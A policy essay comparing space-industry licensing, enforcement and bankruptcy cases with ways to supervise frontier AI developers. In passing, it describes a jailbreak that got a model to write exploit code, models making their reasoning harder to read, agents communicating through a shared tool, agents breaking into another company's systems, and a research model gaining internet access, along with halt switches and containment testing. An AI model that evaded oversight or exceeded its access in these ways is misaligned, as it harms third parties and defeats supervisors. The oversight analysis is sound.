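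Researchers asked for the behavior in these tests, so the results show what models can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. The finding still matters to a supervisor because an AI developer's records could become less informative every year, even if the developer hands over all of them, whereas a satellite's telemetry remains as informative in its tenth year as in its first.

One response would be to add visible reasoning to the list of things a developer may not change without approval. If a new training method made a model's reasoning shorter or harder to read, the supervisor would treat that as weakening a safeguard and ask what the developer had put in its place. Developers might object that hidden reasoning is faster and cheaper, but they would then be asking to give up some safety for speed, and the licensing process is a reasonable place to debate that request.

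### Resident inspectors or periodic audits?

In an *audit*, a team visits the company for a few weeks, perhaps once or twice a year. The FRONTIER Act would work roughly like this for the largest developers, with a private verifier reporting at least every six months. A *resident inspector* works at the company year-round. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and they can enter the control room unannounced.

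Because auditors work outside the company, they can compare several developers, bring in specialists for a particular problem, and ask basic questions that insiders no longer ask. But a company knows when they are coming, and the whole Hugging Face incident was short enough to begin and end between two six-monthly reports.

A resident inspector hears about problems while there is still time to act on them. If a test went wrong, the inspector could attend the next day's meeting and make sure nobody deleted the logs. The inspector also learns how the company normally behaves, which makes it easier to notice when a safety review has become a formality or when a worried engineer has stopped coming to meetings.

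But inspectors stationed on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while inspectors were stationed at the plant. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades run from London, even though one federal regulator alone had about 65 examiners working inside the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted important data from its reports to them. Resident inspectors can also lose their independence by growing too close to the people they inspect, and rotating them only partly solves this problem.

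Resident inspectors seem worthwhile at the handful of largest frontier AI developers, with outside auditors to check both the company and the inspectors. The inspectors would follow internal deployment, large experiments and incidents as they happened. The auditors would examine the safety case and repeat some of the company's tests. Audits and prompt incident reports could be enough for smaller developers, unless one started a training run or experiment that would call for a resident inspector at a larger firm.

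The strongest objection to all this is security, because each person who can reach a developer's weights is one more person a foreign intelligence service could bribe, threaten or hack. An inspector who visits several developers would be an especially good target. If supervision led to the theft of a dangerous model, the theft would do more harm than most of the violations that supervision was set up to find.

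Inspectors rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can question a model, read logs and examine training records on the company's machines and in its buildings, without taking copies away. The company would record what they opened, as it should for its employees. But a company that can see which files an inspector reads can guess what the inspector suspects. An independent security officer could instead keep those records and show them to the company only if something went missing.

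Secrecy can also keep others from learning from an inquiry. NASA gave the FAA only public summaries of its two mishap investigations, because the full reports contained trade secrets, export-controlled data and confidential witness statements. FAA officials told GAO that the summaries were of limited use without the underlying data. The FAA does not publish the Aerospace Corporation's reviews either. When it tried in 2010 to set up a voluntary system for sharing safety lessons, the companies declined to take part. An AI supervisor should expect the same reluctance. It could require each developer to report the general lesson of an incident, for example that agents had found a way to communicate through a shared tool, while keeping the details of the system confidential.

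The supervisor's own files would need protection too. A single archive describing the weak points of every frontier developer would be a major target for spies, and governments do not always guard such files well. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people, mostly applicants for security clearances and their families, from its personnel office. It would be safer to leave the detailed evidence at each company, under the resident's seal, and send headquarters only the conclusions and whatever it needs to act on them.

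## Will the supervisor punish, suspend or revoke?

After an inspector reports that a company has broken a license condition, someone has to decide the penalty. Space regulators have rarely fined companies, and the fines have been small. The FAA seems never to have revoked a launch license for safety reasons. The agency has had more effect by refusing to let a rocket fly again after an accident.

### What American and French law allow

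Under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title, the FAA can suspend or revoke a license over a serious violation or to protect safety, national security or foreign policy. The decision normally takes effect at once and stays in effect while the company contests it. The FAA can also immediately stop a single launch or reentry without suspending or revoking the license. Under its own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compliance and Enforcement* part, it can use this emergency power only when its other powers can't effectively remove the danger.

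Under a separate provision, the FAA may suspend a license after a launch has killed or seriously injured someone, if more deaths or serious injuries are likely. The suspension must be as short as possible and must end once the company has done enough to prevent a recurrence. Congress originally wrote this provision for crew and passengers and extended it to everyone in 2015.

Fines are slower than grounding a rocket, which the FAA can do the same day. The agency must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before it can impose a fine, so collecting one may take months. The statutory limit of $100,000 per violation rises with inflation, and the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) set it at $299,772. That is less than half a percent of SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch, which is about $70 million.

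France's 2008 space law similarly lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorization if the holder breaks its obligations, or if the operation threatens national defense or France's international commitments. Operating without authorization can bring a fine of €200,000, which is no more of a deterrent to a large company than the American limit.

The French law deals better with what happens after the government suspends or withdraws permission to control a satellite already in orbit. The government can order the operator to take steps, at its own expense, to limit the danger, since someone still has to control the satellite. A suspended AI model would also need continued protection, because its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

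### No license revoked for safety

The FAA has licensed more than 1,000 launches and reentries. Companies have let licenses expire, and the FCC cancels satellite licenses when operators miss launch deadlines, but there seems to be no public case of the FAA revoking a launch license because the holder was unsafe.

One explanation is that the agency has had little reason to. No licensed launch has killed a bystander, and the agency can usually get a company to fix a problem by withholding permission for the next flight. The threat of revocation may also lead companies to comply before the agency has to carry it out.

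Another explanation is that the government depends too heavily on SpaceX to use the power, because revoking the company's license would ground the government's own missions. SpaceX carries NASA's astronauts and many of the military's satellites. After President Trump threatened in June 2025 to cancel the company's government contracts, officials reviewed them and concluded that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

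The record can't distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same thing. But it shows that an AI supervisor modeled on the FAA would have a power with no precedent for its use, and that the first use would be a political event whatever the merits.

### Four enforcement cases

Swarm Technologies was a California startup that built communications satellites about the size of a paperback. The FCC refused to authorize four of them in December 2017 because it feared they were too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway, on an Indian rocket, the following month. In December 2018, Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to give the FCC extra notice of its launches for three years. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, doubted that the sum was large enough to deter anyone and thought the bad publicity was more likely to. The company raised $25 million a month after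 the settlement, and within a year the FCC had authorized it to operate 150 satellites.

*SpaceX's SN8*, an early Starship prototype, flew from Texas on December 9, 2020. The FAA had rejected SpaceX's request to exceed the usual limit on public risk, and the company launched without showing that the blast wave from an explosion would stay within that limit. The prototype exploded on landing and hurt nobody. The FAA halted tests at the site that could endanger the public until SpaceX had investigated its decision to launch, including its safety culture, but didn't fine the company. The next prototype flew on February 2, 2021, and the FAA later required an inspector to be on site for each flight.

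Dish Network, a satellite television company, had promised to retire its EchoStar-7 satellite to 300 kilometers above its working orbit, out of the way of other satellites. The satellite ran short of fuel, and Dish left it about 122 kilometers above that orbit. In October 2023 Dish agreed to pay $150,000, about five minutes of its revenue, in the FCC's first penalty over orbital debris.

In September 2024, the FAA proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX over two 2023 launches. For the June launch, it sought $350,000 because SpaceX had used a control room the FAA had not yet approved and had skipped a required readiness check two hours before liftoff. For the July launch, it sought $283,009, the most it could then seek for a single violation, over an unapproved fuel storage site. SpaceX disputed the findings in a letter to Congress, and Elon Musk threatened to sue. Neither side seems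 to have announced a payment, a settlement or a withdrawal. SpaceX did pay an earlier $175,000 penalty for failing to submit collision data before a 2022 launch.

The whole of the 2024 proposal came to less than 1% of the list price of one Falcon 9 launch. If getting approval for a control room would delay a launch by a week, a company that thought only about money would pay the fine and fly. (Most companies think about their reputation with the regulator too, which is probably why violations like these aren't more common.)

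Mike Whitaker, then the head of the FAA, defended the penalties before a House committee by calling them the only tool the agency had for getting compliance on safety. This was legally wrong, because the statute also lets the FAA suspend a license. But he may have been honestly describing which tools the agency thought it could use against its largest licensee.

### Why grounding hurts more than a fine

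After a mishap, the company normally can't fly that vehicle again until the FAA accepts the company's findings or allows an early return to flight. The company loses time until it shows that it can fly safely, even if the FAA never proves that it did anything wrong.

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets were grounded for about 15 days in July 2024 after one failed in orbit while carrying Starlink satellites. SpaceX was launching a Falcon roughly every three days that year, so the grounding delayed about five launches. Most would have carried the company's own satellites, so it lost time rather than customers, but even a small share of the cost of five launches is far more than any penalty the FAA has proposed.

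Musk said in 2023 that SpaceX would spend about $2 billion on Starship that year, or $5.5 million a day. If grounding wasted only a tenth of that daily spending, two days would cost more than the $633,009. The first Starship failure grounded the vehicle for seven months.

Grounding also penalizes a company more as it grows, since a firm that launches every three days loses more in a week than one that launches twice a year. A fixed fine matters less as the company grows. But grounding hurts the government too when it is the customer, and the FAA's early clearances for Starship show how quickly pressure to resume launches can build.

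An AI law could copy the useful part of space licensing by listing the events, such as a loss of control or a theft of weights, after which a developer must stop the kind of work that went wrong and explain what happened before restarting. The supervisor would not have to prove fault while the danger remained. Deciding what counts as the same kind of work would be the hard part, because AI developers have no equivalent of a fleet of identical rockets.

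### What an AI suspension would stop

A launch license covers one main activity, so everybody knows what a suspension means. An order to suspend an AI model could mean several things:

- *Training.* Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can stop a run and resume it later. The main cost is idle equipment. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $4.8 million a day, about 16 times the FAA's maximum fine, though the developer could put the chips to other work.
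- *Internal use.* This is the order that matters most after an incident like OpenAI's in July, and the hardest to check from outside. It could also slow the repair, because staff may need to run the model to find out what is wrong with it.
- *Public access.* A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off everyone within hours. Customers who have built the model into their products lose a working part with no warning.
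- *Sales.* An order could bar new contracts and leave existing customers alone. This punishes the company without reducing the present danger much, so it suits a developer that files late reports better than one whose model is helping hackers.

Punishing the developer, or suspending or revoking its license, would not recall a model whose weights it has already published. The supervisor could order the developer to take down its download page and perhaps get hosting sites and cloud companies to drop the model, which would inconvenience casual users. But anyone who had already saved the file could keep using it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer would have no way to disable those copies.

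The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. This is right about published weights, but controls can work without a physical chokepoint when a model stays on the developer's servers, as the government found in June 2026.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

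The letter barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

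The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the government's account, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration acted as a last resort, after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the jailbreak as making a cyberweapon operable. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

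Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. If so, the order took Fable 5 away from its users to suppress something they could still get from older models. However, these were Anthropic's own tests, and the government has never published its evidence. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this jailbreak, but officials may still have had reason to worry about the next one.

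The government lifted its controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Fortune (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that this clearance also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

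The episode showed for the first time that a government can switch off a leading commercial model within hours. But the government used a power from a law that wasn't written for AI, and it suited the problem badly. A better filter fixed the problem. A law written for AI could have let officials order that filter, or a block on the risky tasks, while people kept using the model for everything else. Rozenshtein notes that barring foreign employees might have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. A French-style order would have let those researchers keep working.

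This case is weaker evidence that the government would suspend a company it likes. The Pentagon had already been fighting Anthropic for months and had labeled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. That was worse than anything Fable 5 is publicly known to have done, but the federal government does not seem to have ordered OpenAI to suspend its work.

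### Was it lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

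Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, but the rule it cited is about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. That rule is hard to apply to ordinary users, such as a nurse in Canada asking for help with a spreadsheet.

There is also some doubt about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they already applied. The government's best reply is that a rival can copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on a huge number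 of the first model's answers, a process called distillation. But Commerce has previously said that potential access to a technology is not the same as releasing it.

A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question, and the next developer to get such a letter will also have to guess at the answer.

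### Requests, a lawsuit and voluntary pauses

Officials can also simply ask developers to pause work. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency wanted a small team working with it to do any further research. Both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

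In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A request is quick and can be much narrower than a license suspension. This one concerned a single line of research. But a company can't appeal a request, and the public can't tell whether the company agreed freely. After the June order, a developer would be foolish to assume that a security agency's request carried no threat.

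California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A lawsuit protects the company from a mistaken or hostile official, because the state has to prove its case in court. But lawsuits are slow. California filed four months after the break-in, and a trial could take years. A judge can order a defendant to stop something before then, but only if the state can make a strong case early, when it has the least information.

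OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some of its own work. Axios reported in August that the company was taking a two-week pause from some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. After a research model gained limited internet access, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

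OpenAI deserves some credit for the pauses, because 11 days without frontier training is expensive and no known order required it. The pauses also weaken the claim that a developer can't stop without ruining itself. But OpenAI decided when the danger was over and who would check, whereas a launch company can't end its own grounding in the same way.

A supervisor could require every large developer to have such a halt system and could hold unannounced drills. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, order frontier developers to install a way to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. CyberScoop doubts that switches alone would solve the problem. Stopping a model's output doesn't remove a program that its agents have already left on somebody else's computer,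 and a switch doesn't help if the company takes two weeks to notice that it should stop the model.

### Anthropic's proposal and Europe's sanctions

Two days before the Commerce letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous AI in an essay, which Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block or deter deployment of a model found to present "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment. He also wanted protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

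Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add civil penalties that are tied to a developer's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. The accompanying framework covers risks including cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that speeds up dangerous research. An agency would review which developers are covered at least once a year, subject to procedural, judicial and structural safeguards.

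Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. That is a fair suspicion of any market leader that asks for rules, but Anthropic soon became the first company to suffer from the lack of them. The proposal's bigger weakness is that its standard, "unacceptable," has no numerical threshold, so the outcome depends almost entirely on who does the outside assessment and how the agency interprets it. The proposal also mainly covers deployment, so it would miss accidents during testing.

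The European Union's AI Act already links penalties to revenue. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model for breaking the Act's rules, giving false information or refusing access to the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $5 billion in revenue could face a fine of $150 million, about 500 times the FAA's limit for one violation.

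The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model. Its officials may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, who can offer commitments instead of facing an order. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

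On paper, the Commission has the best set of sanctions of any Western supervisor of frontier AI, because they range from a request for information to removal from a very large market. But it has had them only since August 2026, and the FAA's history shows why a supervisor shouldn't be judged by its statute. A 3% fine would frighten a developer more than anything in American space law, if the developer believed the Commission would impose it on a company whose models European hospitals and ministries were using.

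### Due process before and after an emergency order

In the United States, the government must normally give notice and a hearing before it takes away something valuable, such as a license. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with more procedure, and the public's interest in acting without delay. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterward. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize spoiled poultry from a cold-storage warehouse before any hearing.

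A mining case is a closer parallel to AI. Federal inspectors can order a surface mine to stop work at once if it puts the public in immediate danger. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld this power, largely because the law gave inspectors specific standards and companies prompt review. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order lapsed after 30 days unless a hearing was held.

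Launch companies have weaker protection against delay. After the FAA suspends a license or stops a launch, the U.S. Code entitles the company to a formal hearing and then judicial review, but it sets no deadline for the hearing, and the order stays in force throughout. A rocket design that may fly for 20 years can survive a slow appeal, but an AI model may be out of date in six months, so winning an appeal after a year would do its developer little good.

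Export control law is even worse for the company, because Congress exempted most decisions under it from the ordinary law that lets courts review agency actions. A company can still raise constitutional objections, but it can't simply ask a judge whether the agency considered the evidence sensibly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found it troubling for the rule of law that so few facts about the June order were public.

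A law for AI could borrow from the mining rules. Before an order takes effect, a named official should have to find in writing that the danger is serious and immediate, state the evidence, and explain why a narrower measure would not work. The order should specify which model, uses and users it covers, and which staff may keep working on the model to repair and guard it. If the order can wait an hour, the official should call the company first, because its engineers may know that the fault is already fixed or that it is worse than the government thinks.

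Within days of the order, the company should be able to put its case to someone who did not issue it, and later to a court. Some of the evidence will be secret, so the company will need lawyers and engineers with the security clearance to see it. The order should expire unless the government renews it with fresh reasons, and officials should say at the start what the company must do to have it lifted. In June, Anthropic had to work out those conditions over two weeks of negotiation. Once it is safe, the government should also publish a version of its reasons so that other developers can check their models for the same fault.

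The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has some of this. But its first order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June controls did, and a developer should not have to wait that long for its first hearing.

An official who must write out the evidence before stopping a model may lose hours while the model attacks somebody's network. This is a reason to let the first order rest on thin evidence but last only two or three days, with each extension requiring more proof. A supervisor that can stop a model briefly, without risking its reputation if it turns out to be wrong, is more likely to act than one that can only revoke the license.

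## What happens when a licensed operator fails, and who pays?

Revoking a license may bankrupt a company, but satellite operators have more often failed because they ran out of customers or lenders. After a bankruptcy, the company's satellites keep circling the Earth at about 7.5 kilometers a second, and they can hit other satellites if nobody steers them. The state that launched them is still liable for the damage, even if the company no longer exists.

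### Iridium, sold for half a cent on the dollar

Iridium offered phone calls from anywhere on Earth through 66 satellites in low orbit. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Iridium*, the system cost $5 billion, the phone was the size of a brick, and calls cost up to $30 a minute. The company went bankrupt in August 1999, nine months after its official launch. SpaceNews (2000) reported that Iridium ended commercial service on March 17, 2000, and that the bankruptcy court let it spend its lenders' cash on winding down.

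Motorola, which had built and operated the satellites, kept the network running for a while so that customers in remote places could find another phone. Meanwhile it prepared to take every satellite out of orbit over 14 months. Dan Colussy, a retired airline executive who wanted to buy Iridium, told Air & Space Magazine that the man in charge of the deorbiting software, whom he later hired, "just had one button to push."

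Colussy's group bought the system in December 2000 for $25 million. The Pentagon made the sale possible because Iridium was the only low-orbit network that covered the whole planet, as the Clinton Library notes in its guide to the White House files. The Defense Department agreed to pay $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price, for two years of unlimited calls by 20,000 government users, with options that could bring the total to $252 million (Spaceflight Now, *U.S. military buys airtime on Iridium satellite system*, 2000). The buyers' representative called the contract a "precondition" for final approval of the sale, according to Good Morning America.

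Motorola refused to support the sale unless the government covered its liability for any harm the satellites caused, and the government agreed in Iridium Satellite's *Indemnification Contract*. In return, the government could order the satellites down at no cost to itself if the new company went bankrupt, changed hands, let its insurance lapse or replaced Boeing as operator. Boeing had to pay the insurance premiums if the company didn't.

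Iridium Satellite's *Transition Services, Products and Asset Agreement* (2000), the buyers' deal with Motorola, required the new company to carry $500 million of insurance per accident, with a year's premium always paid in advance. The policy also protected the United States, China and Russia, whose rockets had all launched Iridium satellites. Motorola lent Boeing its control-room staff for 30 days and provided training and engineering support for 90. For ten years, the company could not wind itself up without first handing over the money for the remaining premiums.

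The buyers also needed the FCC's consent to take over Iridium's radio licenses. The FCC invited comments on a 24% stake held by a Saudi citizen's company. It also had a NASA study of the risk that falling satellites would injure people. The sale could close before the FCC decided, but if the FCC did not approve the takeover within a year, Boeing would have had to start removing the satellites.

These are good terms, and a supervisor for AI could copy several of them. But the negotiators wrote them more than a year after the bankruptcy, when the alternative was losing the network.

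Under the 2000 contract, the government could order down any working satellite after seven years in orbit. Iridium 33, one of the rescued satellites, had been up for more than 11 years when it hit a dead Russian satellite in February 2009. The collision left about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. The government had some reason to leave Iridium 33 in orbit, since the military was using the network, and it is hard for any government to switch off a service it depends on.

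### OneWeb, and a British official's objection

OneWeb, a British satellite internet company, filed for bankruptcy in the United States in March 2020 after launching 74 satellites. The British government and Bharti Global, an Indian telecoms group, bought it that November, each taking about 42%. Milbank's *Space Business Review November 2020* (2020) reports that the owners committed $1 billion in new equity and that the restructuring cut OneWeb's debt by about $3.4 billion.

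Beckett, the top official at the business ministry, had declined to approve Britain's half of the money. In her letter to the minister, *OneWeb request for ministerial direction* (2020), she warned that Britain could lose its entire stake and would probably be asked for more money. She could not call the purchase value for money, so the minister had to order it himself. She considered the likely returns and the diplomatic advantages of owning a satellite fleet, but not what the 74 satellites might cost Britain if nobody bought the company.

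Both of her warnings were fair. In July 2025, Britain put another €163 million into OneWeb's parent company, Eutelsat, as Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee in *Eutelsat Investment Update*. A year later, Britain had a paper loss of £342 million, about two-thirds of its investment, according to TelcoTitans' *Eutelsat/OneWeb*. SatNews (2026) gives almost the same figure.

The 2020 deal gave the government the final say over any sale of OneWeb and over other countries' access to its technology, according to the UK government (2020). The government kept a special share and its national security controls when OneWeb merged with Eutelsat. A supervisor would want the same rights over a failed AI developer, but it could get them through a license without spending $500 million on shares.

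### Kleos, which never quite went bankrupt

Governments don't rescue every operator. Kleos Space, a small Luxembourg company that used satellites to find ships and other sources of radio signals, announced on July 26, 2023 that it could not raise more money. It had 16 satellites in orbit, two of them with problems, according to *Kleos Space files for bankruptcy* (Forrester, 2023).

Kleos put off filing while it looked for buyers, and it still had not filed as of Kleos Space's *Company Update October 2024* (2024), although it had no employees. Three of its satellites were still in orbit, and it is not clear who, if anyone, was controlling them. One came down in December 2025, according to Nanosats Database's *Kleos Space*.

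Luxembourg's government was in regular contact with Kleos and knew it might go bankrupt, according to the economy minister's answer to a member of parliament (Fayot (2023), *question parlementaire n°8194*). The prime minister added that a buyer could take over the company's authorizations or the state could withdraw them (Bettel (2023), *parlamentaresch Fro n° 8196*). Two weeks after Kleos announced its failure, Luxembourg registered eight of its satellites with the United Nations, so other countries knew which government to contact about them. The Luxembourg Space Agency (2024) still listed the company's authorization a year later. There is no public sign that the state took over the satellites or paid anyone to run them.

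This did no known harm, mostly because the satellites were small and flew at about 500 kilometers, where thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. OneWeb's satellites fly at about 1,200 kilometers, where a dead satellite could stay in orbit for centuries.

### What licenses require in advance

States pass space laws partly to protect their treasuries from liability (Dempsey 2016, *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities*). The laws provide four kinds of protection, none of which is fully reliable.

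Most regulators want a disposal plan. The FCC now requires satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their work, down from 25 under the older guideline. But a satellite that needs its engine to come down also needs fuel and a company with staff to send the command. The safest plan is to fly the satellite low enough that it comes down without any action from the operator.

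Some also check an applicant's finances. Under Britain's 2018 space law, for instance, the regulator can license only companies with enough money to do what they propose. These checks go out of date quickly. Luxembourg issued the Kleos authorization on December 23, 2022, seven months before the company ran out of cash.

A consent-to-transfer requirement lets a regulator reject a buyer, as the FCC could have done with Iridium, but it doesn't help if there are no buyers.

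Finally, a state may be able to *direct or take over* an operation. French officials can give an operator instructions at any time. Under Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986, if an operator disobeys, a magistrate can authorize an official to do whatever is needed to meet the country's international obligations. But officials with a warrant still can't fly a satellite without its command codes, a ground station and people who know how to use them, which is why Motorola's 30 days of staff mattered.

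### Who pays for the damage

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage its space object does on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was careless. If the object hits another satellite, the state pays only for damage that was its fault or the fault of people it is responsible for. The Convention sets no limit on the amount. When several states took part in a launch, the victim's government can claim the whole amount from any one of them, and selling the satellite doesn't release any of them.

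Only a victim's government can bring a claim under the convention, and it has to do so through diplomats, normally within a year. If the two governments can't agree, they can set up a commission, but its decision is binding only if both have accepted that beforehand.

The best-known case involved a government satellite. Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Finding and removing it cost Canada about C$14 million, of which Canada claimed about C$6 million. Although Canada had a very strong case, it waited until 1981 to receive C$3 million, about a fifth of what it had spent, and the Soviet Union paid without admitting liability.

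A state that pays for a private company's accident will want the money back, but if the company is bankrupt, the state may have to claim alongside the other creditors. American law therefore requires launch insurance up to the maximum probable loss. FAA rules define this as the largest loss to the public that has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening, so the figure deliberately excludes less likely disasters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law caps the required cover at $500 million for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. The required cover can be lower if insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable price.

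If claims exceed the operator's insurance, the US government may pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. Congress has to provide the money, and it does not cover an operator's willful misconduct.

Suppose the FAA sets the maximum probable loss for a launch at $200 million, and the rocket then falls on a foreign port and does $5 billion of damage.

- The insurer pays the first $200 million.
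- The US government pays the next $4 billion, if Congress agrees.
- The launch company owes the other $800 million. It has only $100 million left, so it goes bankrupt and $700 million remains unpaid.

Because the port is abroad, the United States owes that $700 million too. The convention has no cap, and a state still owes the money if its legislature refuses to approve it. The convention doesn't cover damage to the launching state's own citizens, so if the rocket had fallen on an American port, the victims would have lost the $700 million.

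Launch insurance normally ends about 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket, so it wouldn't cover the damage if a dead satellite hit something ten years later. Iridium's contracts filled that gap for one company. In 2020 the FCC asked for comments on a bond that operators would lose if they failed to dispose of their satellites, and satellite companies objected.

### When an AI developer runs out of money

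A failed AI developer's main asset, its model weights, would be much easier to move than a satellite. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. In a bankruptcy, the company's managers or a court-appointed trustee must get creditors as much money as they can. The highest bidder might be a careful competitor, but it could also be a startup with no security staff or a front for a foreign government. The US government can already block some foreign purchases on national security grounds, but that power does not cover a sale to a reckless American buyer.

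American bankruptcy courts have handled a sensitive asset like this before. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, it held the DNA data of about 15 million customers. A nonprofit led by the company's founder bought the business for $305 million. Bankruptcy law provides for an official to look after customers' privacy, and the court appointed one, but no such official exists for model weights.

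Weights that nobody wants to buy could be worse than weights that find a buyer. A model two years out of date may be worthless to a competitor but still able to help somebody make a pathogen, and its owner would have little reason to keep paying for guards. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when a waste oil company went bankrupt and its trustee abandoned a contaminated site in New York, removing the guards and shutting off the fire-suppression system. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of state laws or regulations reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards. A supervisor could rely on that ruling only if rules for storing dangerous weights already existed, though a state could adopt them without waiting for Congress.

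Hospitals and software companies that use a failed developer's model would also need time to switch. AI agents still running when the developer ran out of money would still have passwords and access to other people's systems, so somebody would have to watch them or shut them down.

The people who know how to do this would be leaving. Security engineers can find other jobs quickly, and a developer can lose its staff without going bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection AI, a developer that had raised more than $1 billion. Inflection continued to exist and kept its models.

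### What a supervisor could require beforehand

Before granting a license, the supervisor should have a wind-down plan that lists every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud companies. The plan should also identify which services would keep running, for perhaps 60 days, and which agents would stop at once. It should name a standby operator, as Iridium's contracts named Boeing, and that operator's engineers should practice on the developer's systems while the developer still has employees to answer their questions.

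It would be better to trigger the plan when the operator has six months' cash left or loses a third of its security team than to wait for a bankruptcy filing. Kleos went at least 15 months without staff and never filed. Under American bankruptcy law, contract terms that punish a company merely for going bankrupt are also generally unenforceable, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel a bankrupt company's licenses because it had missed payments on them.

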